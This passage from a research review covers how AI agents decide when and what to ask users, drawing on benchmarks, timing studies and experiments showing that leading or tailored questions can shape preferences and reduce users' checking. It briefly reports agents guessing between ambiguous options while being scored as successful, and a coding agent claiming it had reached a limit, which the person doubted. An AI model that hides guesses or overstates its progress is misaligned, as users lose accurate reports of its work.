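The design did less well in a later comparison. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the questions an agent ought to ask, and 80 complete ones. Across four models, adding a separate agent raised the share of necessary questions that were asked from 19.3% to 23.6%, but the share of questions asked that were necessary fell from 41.6% to 33.0%. The programs were short, with no large body of code for an agent to explore, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the benefit depends on the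 kind of work.

### When every gap has to be found

Models have memorised many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so they may fill gaps from memory in both tests built on it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) avoids SWE-bench Verified for that reason. Each of its 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries, contains three to five gaps that an agent can neither look up nor realistically guess. For example, a database task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

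They score questions by recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about) and precision (the share of its questions that address a gap), combined as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. One that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
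|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Code, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Much of the sharp fall in success comes from the test's design, because an agent passes only if it resolves every gap. An agent that found each of four gaps with 60% probability would find all four only 13% of the time. In ordinary work, it could miss a gap and still guess correctly. The recall figures are better evidence, and on code no model found even 40% of the gaps.

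Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask clarifying questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ignoring the final reward, a question increases the total reward on average if its chance of finding a gap exceeds 25%, so the model can ask up to three wasted questions for each useful one without a net penalty. Training improved both precision and recall on new tasks, and training on database queries also helped with code repairs.

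### What newer models do

Models from later in 2026 still have trouble choosing which questions to ask. In Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 asked far too few questions when it had an ordinary prompt and low reasoning effort. Of the questions it asked, 59% were necessary, but they covered only 15% of what it needed to know.

Generating several programs and asking wherever they disagree, as in active task disambiguation, had the opposite fault. In Fang and colleagues' trial of one such method, only 17% of the questions were necessary on average, because programs also disagree when one of them has a bug. Their own method, CONTRA, starts from the question:

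1. The model writes many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
2. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs.
3. It keeps the question only if, for some input, at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
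4. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier reply has settled.

This raised GPT-5.5's coverage from 15% to 37%, while precision fell only from 59% to 50%. Because step 3 uses a majority rule, one faulty program isn't enough to keep a question. The work moves from the user to the computer, which has to write and run six programs per candidate.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests even newer models on computer tasks for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. When compared on the same tasks,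 four models did better in the cases where they asked a question than in those where they didn't, and five did worse.

Agents can also achieve a high success rate without asking the questions they should. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), four agents had to act on requests that could refer to more than one item on a website. They got the right result in 78 of 112 runs, but in 69 of those, at least two items still fitted everything the agent knew when it chose, so it had guessed and been lucky. If only success is scored, these guesses count as much as successes reached by asking.

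### When in a task to ask

An early question may concern something the agent is about to find out anyway, and a late one may come after the damage is done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 of the LHAW tasks. They didn't let the agents ask. Instead, they supplied the missing information at a set point in the work, as if the user had just remembered it, and compared the results with runs in which the agent never got it or had it from the start. The numbers are success rates when at least one of three attempts had to work:

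| Test and missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Online tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

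An agent that uses online tools and doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has to find out in the first 10% of the task, which is the first action or two because these tasks take 6 to 20 actions. Knowing which data to use helped less at the start, but its value fell more gradually.

An early answer is usually better than a late one, but a late answer is rarely worse than none. Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that information supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked, but the table gives that little support. In the code repairs, even an answer that came 90% of the way through led to much better results than no answer. The clearest case of harm was for inputs to online tools, with 0.25 for a late answer against 0.33 for none, but that comparison rests on 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference amounts to about two of them.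 The office tasks were so hard that timing made little visible difference to the results. Late answers did waste work there, as the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from zero to 22% as the answer came later.

They also let three models choose when to ask in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Even the models that asked did so late for finding out what the goal is. Pu and colleagues had recorded much higher rates for the same models on tasks from the same source (87%, 79% and 32%, respectively). They may have counted a task if any of three attempts included a question, but the gap is still a reason not to treat an ask rate as a fixed trait of a model.

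An agent that asks questions before starting work should still inspect its materials first. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database request but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps become visible only when the agent sees what the data contain. *SWE-Clar* (2026) suggests that the agent should then ask its questions before it starts coding. Two models each built 100 pieces of software from incomplete client requirements. In one version, the agent inspected the materials and asked all its questions before coding. In the other, it could keep asking while it coded. For one model, 30 tasks passed only when it asked all its questions first, and seven passed only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the numbers were 29 and three.

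Search agents can also put off a question by searching again. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities, such as a description that fits two films. When the prompt didn't mention possible ambiguity, the best model answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Adding a warning about ambiguity raised the average accuracy of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%.

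At the ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user got the step right 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The design nearly guaranteed the first figure, because the simulated user's clue was written to settle the ambiguity. The gap between the other two doesn't show that extra searching made agents worse, since they chose when to keep searching and may have done so on the harder steps. But extra searching didn't substitute for asking a question that only the user could answer.

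### The user's time and attention

All of these tests count questions, but none measures how much answering them tires a person. Gulati and colleagues cite older experiments on interruption that did involve people. Adamczyk and Bailey found in 2004 that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task, and Mark, Gudith and Klocke summed up the effects of interrupted work in 2008 as "more speed and stress".

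If the main burden on users is returning to their own work, the number of interruptions matters more than the number of questions. Suppose each answer takes ten seconds and each return takes two minutes. Three separate questions then take six and a half minutes of the user's time, while the same three in one message take two and a half. But combined questions are harder to read, and the most common fault that Pu and colleagues' judge model found was asking several things at once. A short numbered list would probably still save most of the time.

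In the earlier studies with real people, participants didn't find GPT-4's interviews especially demanding, but some complained that it repeated itself. Judged by that complaint, the 53% of questions in *PersonaCUABench* that asked about something the user had already said are the worst kind, because they take the user's time and suggest that the agent missed the earlier answer.

Questions are more welcome when the user expects them. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review an action first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. Some users don't want to answer at all. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included simulated users who refuse, and counted it as correct to stop asking questions and give them an answer. Other simulated users were vague, went off topic or contradicted themselves,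 and it was usually correct to ask them another question. The ten chat models tested tended to answer too soon, and did worse as the conversation got longer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically analyses the case where one person has several agents at work. The agents' questions wait in a queue for that person, so each one delays the others. A question can therefore be a greater burden on a developer running ten agents than on a developer running one. An agent can search for the missing information itself, ask early and continue with another part of the task while it waits, or stop. Once it has nothing else to do, the best policy depends on how many of its searches have failed, with two thresholds that determine whether it should search again or ask.

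### Questions in everyday use

Commercial coding agents can already ask users questions. Trinh and colleagues mention a tool for this in Anthropic's Claude Code, and interactive modes in OpenAI's Codex and in Cursor. They argue that the agents rarely use these at the right time, though their evidence comes from their own test rather than from customers' sessions.

There is much less evidence from real use than from tests. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports counts from one project in which a person and several coding agents sped up low-level code for graphics processors. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them offered the option of accepting the current state or stopping. Those 24 were more requests for permission to finish than attempts to learn what the person wanted. The questions that changed the course of the work came from the person,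 who asked the agent to look somewhere new or doubted its claim to have reached a limit. One project can't show what is typical, but this one suggests that few of an agent's questions may be clarifying, even when it asks many.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which found that developers rarely specify a task at the start and instead refine it as they see results. A long list of questions at the beginning would suit them badly, because they haven't yet decided some of the answers.

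### Missing facts and preferences

Most of this evidence concerns missing facts, such as an error message, a file or the definition of a quick pit stop. HiL-Bench includes only gaps with a single objective answer. Pu and colleagues set aside requests with several valid readings, and Tao and colleagues leave personal preferences to future work. Facts are convenient to test because a program can check the result and the agent can use the answer as given, whereas it would have to turn an answer about a preference into a weight.

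*iPrefBench* (2026) comes closer to questions about features. Its agents operate a phone for a user with a recorded history. Some of the missing details can be inferred from that history and others are known only to the user, so necessary questions can be distinguished from unnecessary ones. By default, the agents asked about at most 44.3% of the details only the user knew. Adding a separate phase for questions raised both this share and the success rate, but more of the questions were unnecessary.

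Gain per question probably undervalues questions about preferences, because it counts their benefit to only one task. Learning the path to a missing file helps once, but learning that a user would rather change trains than leave before eight can improve every journey the agent books for them. If the agent remembers the answer and the user doesn't change their mind, a question that raises the chance of a good booking by only five percentage points leads to an average of one extra good booking over 20 trips.

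## How being asked changes the user's judgement

An agent that reuses an answer for 20 trips needs that answer to be right, and the wording of the question may have influenced it. If the agent asks, "You'd rather not leave before eight, would you?", a user who never minded early trains may simply agree. Questions can affect people's judgement in at least four ways. In these examples, a program is helping someone find a flat:

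| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting an answer | The program asks, "You'd want a short commute, wouldn't you?" The user says yes because that seems to be the expected reply. |
| Directing attention | The program asks a neutral question about commuting. The user then compares flats by their commutes and overlooks the damp in one bedroom. |
| Forming a preference | The program asks whether the user prefers gas or electric heating. The user has never thought about it, and settles on electric. |
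| Increasing trust in what follows | The program asks about the commute, then recommends a flat close to work. The user feels understood and doesn't notice that the rent is over their limit. |

### Leading questions

*InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulated environment for testing AI interviewers, defines a leading question as one that suggests an expected answer, embeds an assumption or otherwise steers the participant. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, defines the term more broadly to include any question that introduces new content. By that standard, "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" is a leading question if the user hasn't mentioned the laptop, and so is nearly every edge case GPT-4 wrote in the GATE study. The broader definition suits research interviews, where researchers want to record what people say unprompted. A clarifying question often has to raise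 something the user left out, so the narrower definition in *InterviewPlayground* fits it better.

Both projects have a language model label the interviewer's leading questions. The labels show how often such questions occur, but not how they affect the answers. There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model asks one group leading questions about their preferences and another group neutral ones, and researchers then compare what the two groups want.

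The closest experiment concerns memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The table gives the share of the five false details that people later remembered as real:

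| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot reading out the same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also replied to each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Moving the questions from a form to a chatbot made no significant difference (p = 0.594). A chatbot that also replied to the answers produced significantly more false memories than either the form or the chatbot that only asked questions, but the researchers had instructed it to agree with people and reinforce their answers. The extra errors therefore came from confirming the answers, not from asking the questions. Assistants often do something similar when they restate a hesitant reply as a firm requirement. However, the percentages don't apply to preferences, which can't be wrong in the way a memory of a robbery can.

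*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) measured whether people's spending preferences changed after they talked to a chatbot that argued for lower defence spending, argued for higher defence spending, or stayed neutral. After a correction for multiple tests, only the people whose chatbot argued for cuts had changed their views on defence spending significantly. Their views on other spending, such as schools and crime prevention, didn't shift. A clarifying question that happens to lean one way would probably have a smaller effect than a chatbot built to persuade.

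### Changing only the wording

The wording of a question can change which option people pick, even when they know exactly what they value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. It has to assume a rule for how people choose, and it learns the wrong reward if people follow a different one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's choices to fit the assumed rule.

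Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. People would prefer the path that has earned more points so far under a rule called partial return, but the path whose decisions came closer to the best possible under a rule called regret.

In an invented example, the vehicle starts ten moves from a goal worth 50 points and loses a point with each move. Each path shows three moves. Path A turns away from the goal to collect two coins worth a point each, for a score of −1, while path B heads for the goal and scores −3. Path A is better by partial return because it has more points so far. Path B is better by regret because it needs only seven more moves and will finish with 40 points, whereas path A needs 13 and will finish with 36.

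Each of three groups saw a different question:

| Question | Rule it was meant to encourage | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | none | 9 | used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | partial return | 9 | small shift towards the rule (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | regret | 9 | smaller shift, not significant |

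A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Neither of the two new comparisons showed a significant shift towards the intended rule. The researchers had designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, but it moved choices significantly towards regret.

This evidence is thin because the groups were tiny and the significance tests compared individual choices, many of which came from the same person, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. Stronger interventions had clearer effects. Showing people each path's score under a rule, or training them to calculate it, shifted their choices towards that rule, and this held for both rules (p < 0.01). However, training in one game didn't reliably carry over to another.

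Every participant had learned the same scoring system, so the wording changed how they applied their values rather than the values themselves. A user may likewise choose differently when a program asks "Which flat is better value?" than when it asks "Which would you rather live in?" If the program treats both answers as the same evidence about the user's weights, at least one set of weights it infers will be wrong.

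### Preferences formed by the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could distinguish people's values from their answers because they had taught people the values. Outside such a game, people may answer without having a settled value. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them.

Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets:

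| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | 9 chips |

People who were asked whether they would rather play a safer bet or a long shot chose each about equally often. But when they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

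Slovic attributes this partly to attention. A question about price makes people think of amounts of money, so they start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds. A choice makes them think more about the chance of winning. In one experiment, people who reversed their preferences spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. In another, replacing the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners cut the reversals from 41% to 24%.

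Preferences also reverse in choices that don't involve gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

A program searching for flats could find out what a shorter commute is worth to a user by asking them to choose between two flats, or by asking what rent would make the distant flat just as attractive. If commuting matters more to the user than rent, the choice will probably give it a higher weight than the rent question would. On Slovic's view, there may be no true weight for either method to measure.

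### Discovering a preference

The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Preference Discovery* says that people may not know their tastes until they have tried things. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on constructed preferences may have gone too far, and that many preferences are inherent. On this account, the GATE participant who wrote a rule excluding .edu addresses had always regarded them as valid, and only needed to see one to realize it.

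Some of Slovic's own evidence supports the view that people discover their preferences. Economists repeatedly tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals with larger payoffs and clearer instructions. But the reversals disappeared in two studies that used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have learned what they wanted, or just how to give consistent answers.

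Both views predict that people will answer differently after being questioned, so a change in their answers can't show which view is right. Tufano (2008) tested the two against each other in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*. He randomly assigned 200 people to 32 small markets, where they stated how much money they would need to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. The middle bid set the price, and anyone who had bid less drank the mixture and was paid that price. Each market ran for six rounds.

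People were assigned to markets at random, so if they were discovering their own tastes, average bids should have stayed about equal across markets. If the price was shaping their tastes, the averages should have diverged. In the first round, a person's market explained 17% of the variation in bids, no more than chance would produce. By the sixth round it explained 57%, which is strong evidence that the price was shaping tastes.

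The result may not hold for more familiar things. A market price also shows what other people would accept, which a clarifying question usually doesn't. Tufano mentions another experiment that found no significant effect of this kind, and Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence for discovery as mixed. *Does choice change preferences* tested whether choosing an option changes later preferences. Such an effect would be a problem for any system that shows users one pair after another. A large preregistered experiment found no such effect, but it used lotteries with clearly stated cash prizes.

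Researchers could adapt Tufano's test to clarifying questions by randomly assigning people to different sets of questions and having everyone judge the same flats. A difference straight afterwards wouldn't distinguish discovery from construction, because people who were asked about damp may have discovered a concern that the others would share once they thought of it. The researchers would then need to give every group more experience, such as visits to real flats, and test them again. The groups should converge if the questions helped people discover their preferences, but some of the difference should last if the questions helped construct them.

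Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should help people construct preferences. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

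This is good evidence that a question alone is often not enough. It doesn't show whether the examples revealed a taste or created one, and any written reply counted as a preference. In the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, each simulated user has a fixed target item from the start and only gradually becomes aware of its features. Despite the word "construct", the benchmark models users discovering preferences they already have, so it can't detect an agent that talks a user into wanting something else.

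### How small a shift could the GATE test have detected?

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's interviews had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a description of their preferences. A plot showed that the two shares were close to equal, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

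The groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. In the news task, 30 people had written descriptions and 92 had been interviewed. For an article that half the people would want to read, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.25/30 + 0.25/92) ≈ 0.105

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 29 percentage points. To give the study that chance, the interviews would have had to raise the share from 50% to about 79%. With the smaller groups in the email task (26 and 58 people), the difference would have had to be 33 points. Detecting a five-point shift on a single case with the same 80% chance would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

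A shift in the same direction on every case would be easier to detect. If people's share of yes answers has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the news test could have detected an average shift of about 12 points. But questions may well push people in different directions. If an interview persuades one person that they like articles about tennis and another that they don't, the share who say yes stays the same. The comparison also pools three forms of question, so if only the questions about edge cases had an effect, the pooled effect would be about a third as large.

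The larger problem is that the comparison group had spent up to five minutes writing down their preferences, which could itself have directed their attention or helped them form a view. The test therefore compares two ways of asking and can't measure the effect of asking itself. A better design would have people judge some cases before and after an interview, and compare them with a group that did something unrelated between the two rounds of judging.

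The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4's questions pushed most people strongly in one direction, which is some reassurance about leading questions. But the test gives no evidence about whether people check an assistant's work less carefully after answering its questions.

### Checking less after being asked

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how being asked clarifying questions affects users' judgement. Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each person made three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or planning an overnight trip to New York.

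Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether the user would install it or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Its answer then had one paragraph per part, built from text the researchers had prepared.

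One of each person's three answers was correct. The other two each broke one requirement, for example by recommending a lock the user could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. The answers always matched the preferences people had stated. If the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the program picked one at random.

Participants could accept an answer unchanged or mark paragraphs and write what they wanted changed. The results for the two groups were:

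| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s | 0.003 |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 s | 60 s | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Confidence in using the answer, out of 100 | 61 | 68 | 0.032 |
| Felt the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
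| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Errors named in a written request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Errors people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |

The differences in the last four rows all point towards less scrutiny, but none is significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant in general, how useful they found the answers or how mentally demanding they found evaluating them. People who had answered questions were more satisfied. They seem to have concluded that this particular task needed less checking, without trusting the assistant more overall.

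For the people who had answered questions, the location of the error made a large difference:

| Measure | Error in a part they were asked about | Error in the other part | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 60% | 43% | 0.019 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 72% | 59% | 0.037 |
| Named the error | 23% | 37% | 0.019 |
| Later said they had noticed it | 37% | 43% | 0.31 |

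When the error was in the other part, people who had answered questions named it about as often as people who hadn't (37% and 38%), despite spending a third less time reviewing the answer. So the shorter review can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have treated the parts they had discussed as settled, including requirements that the questions hadn't covered.

But the discussed parts were also the only ones that followed people's wishes. People may look over a paragraph more quickly when it matches what they just asked for, even if nobody asked them any questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a tailored answer. People may also read faster about topics they have already considered. To separate these explanations, an experiment could collect people's preferences weeks earlier and tailor the answers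 without asking anything on the day. Another group could answer the questions and then receive untailored recommendations.

Tailoring probably explains some of the higher acceptance, since requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. Acceptance rose about as much for correct answers (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points), so people who had answered questions were more willing to accept both but no worse at telling them apart.

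Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. At these rates, an assistant that asks has to give at least a quarter fewer faulty answers than one that doesn't, or its users will accept more faulty answers in total (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Asking about preferences may not reduce mistakes that much if they concern requirements the user has already stated.

The decisions were imaginary, and people who would have to live in the apartment might check more carefully. The main study also used only broken requirements as errors, because in a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement but only one found a factual error. Errors that contradict a preference the user has just stated might be much easier to notice.

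### Remedies

Neutral wording is the obvious remedy for leading questions. "How do you feel about a 45-minute commute?" doesn't imply an expected answer, though it still draws attention to commuting. The experiment with paths and coins shows that wording can matter, but it compared a plain question with deliberately slanted ones in a game. Nobody seems to have tested whether neutral wording makes a language model's questions to users more accurate. A second model could screen the questions, as in *InterviewPlayground*, as long as it doesn't reject every question that mentions something new.

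Balanced options give each choice comparable advantages and disadvantages. Zheng and colleagues' questions listed a benefit and a drawback for each of the two options, and people still checked less afterwards. Balance may make the answers fairer, but it evidently doesn't prevent misplaced trust. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) gives advice that conflicts with this balance, recommending that the most likely option be listed first and, where it makes sense, selected in advance. That saves time, but the system may then record a default as the user's preference.

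An "it doesn't matter" option would let people answer without making up a preference. Saracay and colleagues' study suggests that many would use something like it, since every participant had at least one feature they couldn't judge without help. "It doesn't matter" and "I don't know yet" should be separate options, because the system can ignore a feature after the first reply but should offer examples after the second. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) compares questions that force a choice among three generated options with questions that also allow a free-text reply. Its users are simulated and have fixed private facts, so the comparison can't show whether allowing free text stops real people from making up an answer.

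Restating the user's requirements after the answer is meant to reduce misplaced trust. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, interface cues that separate what the assistant has personalised from what it has checked, and a follow-up question that asks the user to compare the plan with their requirements. In their experiment, the requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so displaying them again would probably do little. It might help more to put each requirement next to the detail that is supposed to meet it, such as "installation within one week" beside "delivery in two weeks". Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which making people stop and think reduced their reliance on bad advice, but people liked those systems less.

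They also propose that the assistant itself run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, since users are least likely to catch errors there. This is untested too, but it takes none of the user's time, and the assistant already has a record of its questions.
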